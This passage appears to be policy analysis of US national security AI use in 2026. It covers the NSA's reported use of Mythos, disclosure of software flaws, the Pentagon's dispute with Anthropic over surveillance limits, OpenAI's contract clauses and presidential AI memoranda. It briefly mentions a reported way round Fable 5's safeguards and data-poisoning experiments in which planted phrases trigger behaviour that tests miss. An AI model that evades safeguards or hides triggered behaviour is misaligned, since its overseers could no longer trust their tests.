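The Financial Times reported in early June that the NSA was using Mythos "for offensive cyber operations" and that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers inside the agency. *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (Ferreira, 2026) covered the story on 5 June. According to TechSpot, the engineers' job was to guide the agency's use of the model and adapt it to particular tasks. Someone close to the arrangement told the Financial Times that Mythos would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China and Iran.

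It is unclear whether the engineers help with live operations, or whether the NSA has used Mythos in any. The agency would neither confirm nor deny the report, and Anthropic did not comment. The account is plausible because breaking into foreign networks is part of the NSA's work. But Anthropic had presented Mythos as a defensive tool, and in March the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA, had declared the company a supply-chain risk.

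If the report is right, the engineers may have conflicting duties. Anthropic's policy is to tell developers about flaws its own researchers find. If an engineer at the NSA saw Mythos find a flaw in widely used software, secrecy rules would probably bar them from warning the developer, or even from telling the colleagues who run Anthropic's disclosure programme. Neither organisation has explained how it would handle this.

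### Losing access in June

In June Anthropic released two newer models. Fable 5, for the public, had safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5, for a limited group of organisations, was the same model without some of those safeguards. On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic disabled both for every customer because it saw no other way to be sure of complying.

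The order gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company understood that somebody had shown the government a way round Fable 5's safeguards, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular program's code and fix any flaws. Anthropic argued that other public models could do the same and that defenders did this every day. If its account is accurate, the government treated a routine repair request as evidence of danger, though with a model like this a request can be both routine and evidence of danger.

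DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* that the NSA's red teams lost Mythos 5 because their authority to use it came through Project Glasswing. Other parts of the agency may have had access by another route. The red teams may still have had an older model, Mythos Preview, because the order did not cover it. IBTimes UK reported that some American partners in Glasswing had kept that model.

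The government eased its restrictions in stages. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that on 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". Anthropic described these partners as a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fortune (2026) reported on 1 July that the government had relaxed the controls and that Fable 5 was available again worldwide. GovCon Wire's *Anthropic Restores Access to Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* confirms that both models returned. It is not publicly known whether the NSA's red teams regained access to Mythos 5.

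### What an agency loses when a model disappears

Suppose a red team has used Mythos to list 40 suspected flaws in a classified system and has confirmed 15 of them when it loses access to the model. Its specialists must now check the other 25 by hand, which could take weeks. Retesting the system after engineers repair the 15 confirmed flaws also becomes harder, because the team cannot repeat the search with Mythos. If a weaker model finds nothing, the repairs may have worked, or the model may have missed flaws that Mythos would have found.

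Keeping a second supplier's model ready would reduce the damage, and the joint task force's interest in several companies is consistent with this approach. The team would have to test the second model on the same systems in advance to learn what it misses.

An agency can also keep its access to a model but lose some of the computing capacity it needs to use it. That spring the White House rejected Anthropic's plan to give Mythos to about 70 more companies, partly because officials feared that extra users would limit the government's own use of the model, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. A shortage of computing power could slow an agency's work during an attack on many organisations, when all of them would want the model at once.

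Running a copy on the agency's own computers would solve the capacity problem, but would also change what the supplier can see and do. The NSA's terms are not public, so the table shows how such arrangements usually work.

| Where the model runs | What the supplier can see | What the supplier can do |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier's cloud service | Requests and answers, if the contract lets it keep them | Watch for misuse, change the model or end access |
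| An isolated classified network | Only what the agency chooses to send out | Withhold updates and support, but not switch off the copy remotely |
| An isolated network with the supplier's engineers on site | What the agency shows the engineers, who normally cannot pass it on | Adapt the model and object to misuse they happen to see |

Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to get round the safeguards. It could not do this for a model on an isolated network, and the NSA would have to watch for misuse by its own staff. Anthropic could still train a model to refuse certain tasks before handing it over, but it would not know if the agency later found a way round the refusals.

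A local copy of Mythos 5 might not have helped the red teams in June, because they had lost their authority to use the model. The presidential rules on national security AI prohibit supplier shut-off, but in June the supplier was obeying a government order.

### Repairing a flaw or keeping it for espionage

When the NSA finds a flaw in software that both Americans and its foreign targets use, it has to decide whether to tell the developer. A repair would protect everybody, including the targets. If the NSA keeps quiet, it can use the flaw to spy, but so can anyone else who finds it.

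The best-known example began with a flaw in Microsoft Windows that the NSA reportedly exploited for more than five years. After someone stole EternalBlue, the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw, the NSA warned Microsoft, which issued a patch in March 2017. Hackers published the tool in April. In May, criminals used it in WannaCry, malicious software that locked computers around the world and disrupted hospitals in England, where many machines still lacked the patch.

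The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it secret, under a charter that the White House published in November 2017. An agency that finds a new flaw submits it for review, and other agencies have five working days to say whether they have an interest in it. A board drawn from about ten departments and agencies then decides, based on how widely people use the software, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much harm it could do and how useful it is for intelligence. The board reconsiders the flaws it keeps secret every year. The NSA runs the secretariat, although it has more to gain from secrecy than most other members. The charter also lets agreements with companies or foreign governments restrict disclosure.

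The government disclosed 39 flaws through this process in the 2023 financial year, according to the unclassified part of a report to Congress, which did not give the number kept. TechSpot reported that Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by early June 2026. If agencies submitted that many and the board spent 15 minutes on each, the meetings would take 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work. The board would have to decide on flaws in batches or let software recommend decisions. A simpler solution would be to disclose every flaw unless an agency asked to keep it, so that the board reviewed only those requests.

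AI also makes it harder to keep a flaw secret, because more people can find it:

**Chance that nobody else finds the flaw in a year = (1 − p)ⁿ**

Here p is the chance that any one other searcher finds the flaw that year, and n is the number of other searchers. If p is 2%, the flaw has a 90% chance of staying secret with five other searchers, 36% with 50 and 2% with 200. Project Glasswing had about 50 member organisations in the spring and about 200 by June, though they did not all search the same software.

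The formula assumes that the searchers work independently, but they don't if they use the same model. If Mythos easily finds a flaw for the NSA, it will probably find it easily for anyone else who points it at the same program, which makes the flaw a poor one to keep secret. The NSA might answer that it needs some flaws to stay secret for only a few weeks. But if flaws are now plentiful, the agency loses less by disclosing any one of them, because it can soon find another.

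### Flaws reported and flaws fixed

Disclosing a flaw protects people only if someone then fixes it. In April, fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities Mythos had found were fully patched, according to Carlini and colleagues. This was partly because Anthropic had specialists check the most serious reports before sending them out. The specialists agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 cases, which suggests that most of the reports deserved attention.

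Some developers can fix large numbers of flaws. Mozilla, which has paid security staff, patched 271 in a single version of Firefox while testing the model, according to IBTimes UK. Volunteers maintain much other open-source software, and they have no extra time to handle the reports a program can produce overnight.

Delaying patches is also risky. Anthropic has promised to publish details of some flaws within 135 days of reporting them, whether or not a patch is ready. Once a patch is released, attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw, and may exploit it before users install the patch. Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos could turn known flaws of this kind into exploits, so users have a reason to install patches quickly.

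But a patch changes working software, and sometimes it breaks it. Testing the patch first makes sense when:

**Chance of a break-in while testing × cost of the break-in < Reduction in the chance of failure × cost of the failure**

Suppose 5% of untested patches take a network down for three days, and a week of testing cuts that to 1%. Testing saves an average of 0.12 days of lost service per patch (0.04 × 3). If a break-in would do as much harm as 100 days without the network, testing is worthwhile only when the chance of a break-in that week is below 0.12%. An isolated classified network may well meet that condition, but a public website with a widely known flaw usually will not.

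Ten times as many patches will cause about ten times as many failures even if staff test each one just as carefully, which they are unlikely to have time to do.

### The NSA outage of November 2026

On 17 November 2026 NSANet, the internal network that NSA employees use to share classified information, began working only intermittently. The agency told staff at its headquarters in Fort Meade, Maryland, to stagger their arrivals so that tens of thousands of people would not log in at once. Matishak (2026) reported in *NSA Net, agency’s classified internal network, faces unspecified disruptions* that backup centres around the country were expected to take over some of the work. By evening the agency had closed the headquarters to most employees.

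The disruption lasted three days. On Friday the NSA was operating under "normal conditions, with exceptions", according to *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026). Unnamed sources said intelligence work had continued throughout.

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, attributed the outage to patches for PHP, a programming language that many websites use. He said some systems had not come back up as expected after staff patched them. Two sources in CBS News' *NSA's classified internal network goes down, sources say* also blamed patching. The NSA mentioned only a "temporary degradation during scheduled routine maintenance".

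Banks, airlines and Microsoft had suffered outages in the same week, so many people suspected an attack. The White House's *No Indication of a Cyberattack* (2026) stated that the administration saw no sign of one. Clayton told Congress the same, and Warner, a Democrat with access to secret briefings, agreed in a statement quoted by WOKV's *National intelligence director says no signs of cyberattack amid tech outage concerns*. Chuck Schumer, the leading Senate Democrat, was less satisfied and asked for a team of intelligence professionals to challenge the official explanation and report by 1 December, according to Matishak's *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (2026).

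The evidence that patching caused the outage is fairly good, because Clayton's account matches those of several unnamed insiders. AI's role is less certain. The Indian Express' *US security communications network goes down, ‘code orange’ issued* reported that AI tools had helped researchers exploit the PHP flaws, which had come to light in October. But Matishak reported that it was unknown whether AI or people had found the flaw, and nobody has publicly connected it with Mythos. Clayton told Congress more generally that "the rate of patching" was increasing, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *DNI Clayton* (2026).

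The outage may have had other causes. One person told Matishak that NSANet had been unstable for weeks, so the patches may have brought down a network that was already in poor condition. The agency's computers also failed for three days in 2000, which investigators eventually blamed on a software anomaly and infrastructure problems.

An organisation can limit such failures by patching a few machines first and keeping a tested way to roll back. Nothing public shows whether the NSA did either. Both take time, and an agency that believes a model can find vulnerabilities in its classified systems within hours will be tempted to skip these precautions.

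## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over surveillance limits

By the time the NSA began using Mythos, the Department of Defense had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The two had fallen out because Anthropic would not allow its Claude models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the best account of how this happened, because the two sides did not dispute most of the facts in it.

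American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but still prohibited the two disputed uses, as it always had. By January 2026 its usage policy for the department allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in all the department's AI contracts.

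Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He called the company's concerns "understandable" but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The second threat implied that the military needed Claude, which conflicted with calling its supplier a risk. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk designation. He also barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with the company, though government lawyers later conceded that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the department, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department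 of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

### Data the government can buy

The surveillance half of the dispute was mainly about commercial data. Apps and advertisers collect records of where people go, what they search for and what they buy, and data brokers sell these records in bulk. The Atlantic reported that the deal collapsed after Anthropic learned on the final Friday that the Pentagon still wanted to use the company's AI to analyse bulk data on Americans. Tech Policy Press also concluded that stockpiles of such data appeared to be central to the dispute. The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for mass surveillance, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. Both accounts could be true if officials do not regard analysing purchased data as surveillance.

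Suppose a broker sells a month of location records for 500,000 phones in an American city, without names. An analyst asks a model which phones were at an antiwar march on Saturday and where each one spends the night. The overnight location is usually a home address, and property records often supply a name. Nobody has intercepted a message or asked a judge for permission. At an hour per profile, a person would need about 250 years of full-time work to profile all 500,000 phones. The amount of work involved used to protect people's privacy, but a model removes most of it.

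Fortune (2026) described the legality of analysing Americans' data on this scale as murky. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a person's phone location history from a phone company. The DIA told Congress in 2021 that it did not think the ruling applied to data it bought. A contract allowing "all lawful uses" could therefore cover the analysis of the march.

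Anthropic reportedly accepted the use of Claude on material collected under foreign intelligence law, and its policy for the department allowed foreign intelligence analysis. Treating this material differently from purchased data has some logic, because Section 702 collection is subject to targeting rules, recorded searches and court oversight, while purchases have no comparable system of approval.

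But foreign intelligence material also contains Americans' messages. A limit on commercial data would not protect Laura Reed, the hypothetical supplier in Ohio whose emails to an arms dealer ended up in the Section 702 database. The digital rights group EFF points out that the government has for years described its mass surveillance of Americans as incidental to spying on foreigners. Anthropic's position makes more sense as a judgement about scale, since brokers hold data on nearly everyone, while Section 702 reaches people in contact with foreign targets. The position still depends on agencies following the search rules, which the FBI's filters show they have not always done.

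### OpenAI's surveillance clauses

OpenAI reached an agreement with the department on the day Hegseth announced the designation. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) contains extracts from the contract and an amendment announced on 2 March. The full contract is not public, and its other terms could weaken or strengthen the published clauses.

The original clause banned "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons’ private information". The amendment added that, "consistent with applicable laws", the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. A further sentence states that the department understands this to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including through the use of commercially acquired personal data.

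| Wording | What it forbids | What it may permit |
|---|---|---|
| "Unconstrained" | Monitoring Americans with no limits at all | Monitoring under some limit, such as a written purpose |
| "Private information" | Unconstrained monitoring of, for example, emails | Any use of data that brokers sell openly |
| "Intentionally" | Setting out to spy on Americans | Analysing Americans' messages collected along with a foreigner's |
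| "Consistent with applicable laws" | Whatever the listed laws forbid | Possibly everything those laws allow |
| "Deliberate tracking" | Following a chosen American with purchased location data | A single question about a crowd |

The amendment closed the most obvious gap in the original contract. SiliconANGLE (2026) explained that the original mentioned only private information, which left the department free to use data from brokers.

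"Consistent with applicable laws" is the hardest phrase to interpret. It could mean that the department must obey the law and also must not use the system for domestic surveillance, or that the ban covers only what the law already prohibits, which would add almost nothing. The reference to commercial data supports the stronger reading, because the law mostly allows that practice and there would be little point in naming it unless the clause restricted it. But the sentence begins "the Department understands", which is weaker than a plain promise.

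The amendment should stop an analyst from asking for the names of everyone who attended the march. But an analyst who searched the same data for signs of foreign influence, and received the marchers' names as a by-product, could argue that any surveillance of Americans was unintentional.

OpenAI also maintains that the contract ties its limits to the surveillance laws as they stand today, so later changes to those laws could not loosen them. The published text does not clearly do this, since it gives a date for the version of the weapons directive it cites but refers to the surveillance laws only by name. The authorities it lists include Executive Order 12333, which a president can rewrite alone. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* argued that contract law does not usually work the way OpenAI's interpretation assumes.

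If the amendment is as strong as OpenAI believes, the department accepted a limit on commercial data three days after punishing Anthropic for insisting on its own surveillance limit. Officials may have changed their minds, or they may think the clause adds little to existing law. OpenAI's account supports the second explanation, since the company says the department already considered mass domestic surveillance illegal.

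The amendment came with an assurance that the department's intelligence agencies, including the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services. OpenAI announced that serving them would require a new agreement, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it would require "a follow-on modification to our contract", Townhall reported. The assurance is not in the contract language OpenAI published, and the two parties could sign a modification in secret.

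The assurance is also narrow. Poulson reported in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that OpenAI had a $3.5 million contract with Cyber Command when it announced the amendment. The contract does not break the assurance because Cyber Command is a military command, not an intelligence agency.

### Two designations and two courts

The department designated Anthropic under two different laws, and the company challenged the designations in separate courts. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in California blocked the first designation and the orders from Trump and Hegseth. The government appealed, but both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the court in Washington ruled on the second designation.

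The law behind the first designation concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a national security system. The government justified the designation with a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, which warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. By August the government had backed away from the claim that the company could access deployed models. In her final decision on 27 August, Lin found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. The evidence included an email from Michael to Amodei on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, that said, "I think we are very close here." Lin left the department free to choose another supplier.

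The challenge to the second designation went straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit. In the court's *Order* (2026) of 8 April, three judges refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case. According to MeriTalk, they weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war. They had yet to rule on whether the designation was lawful.

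On 25 September the same judges upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the department considered necessary and authorised by contract. In his view the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). A supplier can therefore count as a risk without a bad motive. The majority also rejected Anthropic's claims that the designation violated its rights to free speech and due process, although Lin had upheld such claims in the California case. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon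 designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The majority's reading could reach well beyond Anthropic, because developers train nearly all commercial models to refuse some requests. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, similarly arguing that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case.

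For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' Pentagon work, while other federal agencies may use Claude. Neither court has decided whether the Pentagon may use AI to analyse bulk data on Americans.

### Officials, suppliers or Congress

The government's case is strongest on accountability. Voters can remove a president and Congress can question a defence secretary, but neither controls a company's usage policy. If suppliers set the limits, an agency that buys from four companies might have to follow four sets of surveillance rules, and each company could rewrite its own.

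Officials also fear that a supplier's veto would endanger operations. In a court declaration, Michael stated that Anthropic's leaders said at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. If analysts learned that a foreign group planned to attack an American airport that evening, they might want to compare its members' phones with purchased location data. Waiting for a company to approve the search could take too long, and its executives might not be cleared to see the evidence.

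Much of this danger comes from approving exceptions case by case. If the department knows a limit in advance, it can keep another supplier's model ready for the forbidden task. Anthropic also offered to help the department move to another supplier, and the company could not switch off a deployed copy of Claude.

A hidden limit would be harder to plan for. Government lawyers warned that Anthropic could "surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model in advance". The department tests each version before using it, but the data-poisoning experiments with planted documents suggest that tests can miss behaviour that only a particular phrase sets off. However, any supplier could alter a model this way, and the government conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models.

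Anthropic's main argument, as Amodei wrote to Michael, is that AI greatly expands what surveillance of Americans can do and that current laws do not address the change. The company was also concerned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. A developer knows its model's faults better than most customers do, so it has good reason to decline work it thinks the model will do badly. Declining does limited harm when the customer can go elsewhere, and Hegseth told Amodei that the department had "many other vendors to choose from".

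However, a company can drop its limits whenever it chooses. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions during the negotiations, and the Americans whose data was at issue had no say in which two it kept.

Congress could settle the matter for every agency and supplier at once. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said people's safety should not depend on trusting AI companies or spy agencies, TechRadar reported. In July, OpenAI wrote that companies should help inform decisions about military AI, "not make them alone", and it backs legislation on the highest-risk uses, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

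Congress already has a model for limiting government purchases of commercial data. In April 2024 the House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped police and intelligence agencies from buying many kinds of personal data, but the bill died in the Senate. Such a law would be better than a contract because courts could enforce it and the public could read it. But Congress has not even renewed Section 702, and until it acts on commercial data, officials and suppliers will keep setting the limits between themselves.

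### Enforcing a contract on a classified network

Anthropic could not check whether the department kept to Anthropic's usage limits. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the usage policy as "purely contractual". Software in the government's version of Claude gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could see neither the prompts nor the scores, and the software could not block anything. If an analyst had loaded a city's location records into Claude, Anthropic would probably have found out only through a leak.

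OpenAI has more ways to check. Its models run only in the cloud, it operates its own safety software there, and some of its staff have security clearances and work with the government. OpenAI says this lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines.

Seeing the prompts helps, but a prompt may not show whether a request is forbidden. "Which of these 400 phones were at both addresses?" could be ordinary foreign intelligence work if the phones are in Yemen, but it could be monitoring that the amendment prohibits if they are in Ohio and the data came from a broker. Map coordinates would reveal the location, but an analyst could replace them with code numbers. An OpenAI engineer with clearance might understand what was happening but be unable to tell the public or most colleagues.

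A model's refusals are the one limit that still works when the supplier cannot see how the model is used. Refusals have the same trouble with context, and the department has tried to reduce them. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found a request for "minimal refusal rates" in an OpenAI contract document that the department had released after a lawsuit. A separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI agreed to a version of the contract with the same number. OpenAI insists that it rejected the phrase and that the released document was an early draft. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the released document was the signed version, then withdrew this hours later.

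Even a supplier that discovered a breach would find it hard to act. OpenAI says it could end the contract, but Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, notes that a breach by the government does not usually entitle a contractor to do so, although this agreement may give OpenAI broader rights. Presidential rules issued in June 2026 also prohibit suppliers from shutting off national security AI. If OpenAI stopped work based on its reading of an ambiguous word such as "intentionally" and a court disagreed, it could owe damages.

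Clearer definitions would reduce that risk. Giving a security-cleared outside auditor access to the prompts and records of the data's origin would reduce it more, because the auditor could see whether the data came from phones in Ohio or Yemen. OpenAI's published clauses do not provide for such an auditor.

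## US presidential rules for AI in national security, 2024 to 2026

A president can set rules for every national security agency at once, without waiting for Congress or bargaining with a supplier, but the next president can cancel them just as easily. On 24 October 2024 President Biden issued National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), with a framework of detailed safeguards. President Trump replaced NSM-25 on 5 June 2026 with National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which leaves most of the detail to later documents. Three days earlier he had signed an executive order that gave the NSA a central role in testing new commercial models.

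### The 2024 safeguards

The White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024) told agencies to adopt AI quickly and to manage its risks, among which it listed automation bias and models that reveal their training data. The detailed rules were in a companion document, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI: Governance and Risk Management Framework* (2024). Several of its prohibitions affected intelligence work. Agencies could not use AI to:

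- profile, target or track people based solely on their exercise of constitutional rights, such as free speech and assembly
- work out someone's religion, ethnicity or political identity from biometric data alone
- issue reports or analysis based solely on AI output without warning readers of that fact

Other uses were allowed but counted as "high-impact", which meant that extra safeguards applied. The general test was whether the AI's output was a principal basis for a decision that could seriously endanger safety, privacy, civil liberties or national security. The framework presumed that certain uses met this test:

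- classifying a person as a suspected terrorist or other threat, to inform decisions that could affect their safety, liberty or job
- using AI as the only means of producing and distributing finished intelligence analysis
- running malicious software that lets AI spread, rewrite code or disrupt critical infrastructure without human oversight

A program like SKYNET would have fallen into the first group if its scores informed such decisions. The rule covered any individual, so it would have applied to a foreign journalist such as Ahmad Zaidan. The third group could have included an automatic counterattack that shut down a hospital. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not cover such counterattacks.

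Before using high-impact AI, an agency had to record what the system was for, why it suited the task better than the alternatives and how it might fail. It also had to test the system in realistic conditions. The agency was not supposed to use the system unless the test confirmed that it worked and its benefits meaningfully outweighed the remaining risks. Someone outside the development team had to evaluate the system "to the extent practicable". Agencies also had to train operators in the system's limits, guard against automation bias, make clear who was accountable and keep monitoring the system in service. A separate provision required them to set rules for models trained on information that later proved to be improperly obtained. Intercepted calls create this problem for Unit 8200's model.

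An agency's chief AI officer could waive any of these practices for up to a year at a time. The officer had to find in writing that following the practice would increase risks to safety or privacy, gravely damage national security or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The department head and the president's national security adviser had to be told of each waiver within three days. The adviser also received a yearly inventory of high-impact uses. The public would have seen much less, mainly the number of waivers, any categories of AI that departments added to the lists, and the unclassified parts of oversight reports.

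The framework left enforcement to the agencies. Each agency decided whether its own uses were high-impact, and the official who granted waivers was also responsible for promoting AI. Agencies had until 22 April 2025, three months after Trump returned to office, to start following the practices, so the practices were compulsory for little more than 13 months.

### The four pillars of NSPM-11

The White House memorandum of June 2026 sets policy under four headings, which it calls pillars:

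- **Adoption** means getting the most advanced models to national security staff "without delay" and removing unnecessary barriers.
- **Adaptation** means using commercial or open-source AI from a range of suppliers, and building systems inside government where commercial ones are unsuitable.
- **Assurance** means that systems must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, that agencies must test them, and that no supplier may be able to disable them.
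- **Accountability** means that use must be lawful and that commanders and agency heads answer for it.

The accountability pillar forbids agencies to use AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". Existing law already forbade unlawful surveillance, so this adds little, though "unauthorized" may also cover breaches of an agency's internal rules. For example, an analyst might ask a model to identify everyone whose phone was at an antiwar march. The 2024 framework prohibited this if the only reason was that they had marched, although the analyst could have offered a second reason. Under NSPM-11, whether the analyst may do this depends on whether the search is lawful, which was the point in dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

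The memorandum is more specific about suppliers. Agencies must ensure that no company or adversary is able to "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" a system that the armed forces depend on. The memorandum adds "without Federal Government knowledge and approval", but it is unclear whether this phrase applies to all of these actions or only to modification. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* applies it to all of them.

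Read literally, the clause would rule out any model that runs on its supplier's own cloud, because the supplier could turn off the computers. But agencies may meet the requirement "through contractual clauses or other means", so a supplier's promise not to switch a system off may be enough. The clause also leaves unclear whether a developer's training a model to refuse some requests counts as a supplier preventing its use.

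Agencies must, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the four pillars, including work they do as subcontractors. One refusal would probably not be enough to trigger this clause. As written, it could also apply to a company that repeatedly helped with unlawful surveillance. In *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI and streamline procurement* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expected agencies to turn the pillars into contract terms. An agency that still needs a company can grant it an exception for up to a year, and must report this to two presidential assistants within 30 days. Unlike the 2024 waivers, which excused agencies from safeguards, these exceptions let suppliers keep their contracts.

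Under NSPM-11, responsibility for lawful use stays with "commanders, directors, and heads of agencies". Small Wars Journal described commanders as "personally accountable", but the memorandum does not use the word "personally" or set any penalty. Commanders can also be held to account only if someone discovers and traces the mistake. The 2024 framework required agencies to document AI incidents and protect staff who reported misuse. NSPM-11 requires neither, though the policies it orders could.

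### One report-drafting tool under both sets of rules

Suppose the NSA wants a language model to draft reports from intercepted emails. In one email, Laura Reed, a hypothetical supplier in Ohio, quotes an arms dealer a price for machine parts. The model wrongly writes that an American company "has agreed to supply" him.

Under the 2024 rules, the NSA's duties would have depended on how much of the work it left to the model. The rules prohibited sending the model's draft straight to readers without a warning. Sending it with a warning was allowed but counted as high-impact, so the assessment, testing and training requirements applied. If an analyst checked and edited each draft, the NSA would have needed those safeguards only if the reports met another part of the high-impact test, for example by labelling people as threats. This created a loophole, because a ten-second glance from an analyst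 was arguably enough for a report to no longer count as "based solely on AI outputs".

The realistic test was the safeguard most likely to have helped Reed. If the model mistakes a price quotation for an agreement in 2% of such emails, a test on 300 of them should show the error about six times. The NSA could then have corrected the tool or told analysts to check every claim that somebody had agreed to something.

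NSPM-11 also requires testing, but its public text does not specify what a system must achieve to pass, and it contains no rule on reports that nobody has checked. Section 702's rules on handling Reed's messages still apply because they come from a separate law.

| Question about the tool | 2024 memorandum and framework | Public text of NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Can it issue a report that no person has checked? | Only with a warning, and with the high-impact safeguards | No specific rule |
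| What must the NSA do before using it? | If high-impact, assess the risks, test it realistically and train its users | Test it, to a standard the text does not set |
| What if it fails the test? | The NSA should not use it | No specific rule |
| Can the supplier switch it off? | No specific rule | No, at least without government approval |
| Can the NSA skip a safeguard? | Yes, with a waiver that enters a public count | The text sets few specific safeguards to skip |
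| Who answers for a false report? | The people the agency names as accountable | Commanders and agency heads |

The newer rules are stronger on control over suppliers. NSPM-11 requires the NSA to know about and approve any material change to a model, which matters because the agency's earlier test results might not apply to the updated version. The approval requirement can also delay repairs. If a supplier discovered that its model was misreporting quotations as agreements, it would need approval before fixing the fault, and analysts might keep using the faulty version in the meantime.

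### What the memorandum has produced

The most important document for a tool like this is a policy on governing AI in national security systems. NSPM-11 required it within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, from the White House budget office and the Committee on National Security Systems, a group of agencies that sets security rules for such systems. A classified annex was due by the same date. The policy does not appear to have become public. It may be late, or the government may have issued it in secret.

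The policy should match the rules for civilian agencies "to the extent appropriate". The budget office set those rules in April 2025, and they require testing, impact assessments and human oversight for high-impact AI. A policy that followed them closely would restore much of the 2024 framework, but "to the extent appropriate" lets the drafters leave any of it out.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM 12*, dated 12 June, sets out how the committee works and what the NSA's director does as "National Manager" for national security systems. Norris reports in *Trump Signs NSPM-12, Overhauling Cybersecurity Rules for National Security Systems* that the director gained government-wide power to issue emergency directives. The NSA, one of the heaviest users of AI among the agencies, therefore also helps decide how securely all of them must run it.

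NSPM-11 orders a roadmap for computing facilities, due on 3 September, that should include a range for testing national security AI if Congress provides the money. The NSA and the director of national intelligence had until 3 October to submit standard AI testing methods for review before publication "where appropriate". A range and agreed methods could help with the report-drafting tool, because agencies could compare several models on the same intercepts.

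Agencies also had until 3 October to change their buying procedures so they could quickly adopt new models from several suppliers. The memorandum does not require them to publish the changes. The move to several suppliers had already begun. In May, according to the fact sheet, the Department of Defense announced agreements with eight AI companies for its classified networks.

The department has published detailed safeguards for one use of AI, writing software. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction that took effect on 8 September. The instruction treats code written by AI as "unverified input" and requires a person to review and approve any change AI makes to functions that matter for safety or security. Teams must keep a record of the models they used. Suppliers must let officials audit the use of their services and guarantee that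 government data will not be used to train models outside the department. MeriTalk's account does not link the instruction to NSPM-11, but the instruction shows that the department can publish specific rules for AI without exposing secrets. A similar rule for intelligence would treat a model's summary of Reed's emails as unverified until an analyst had read the emails.

### The NSA's part in testing new models

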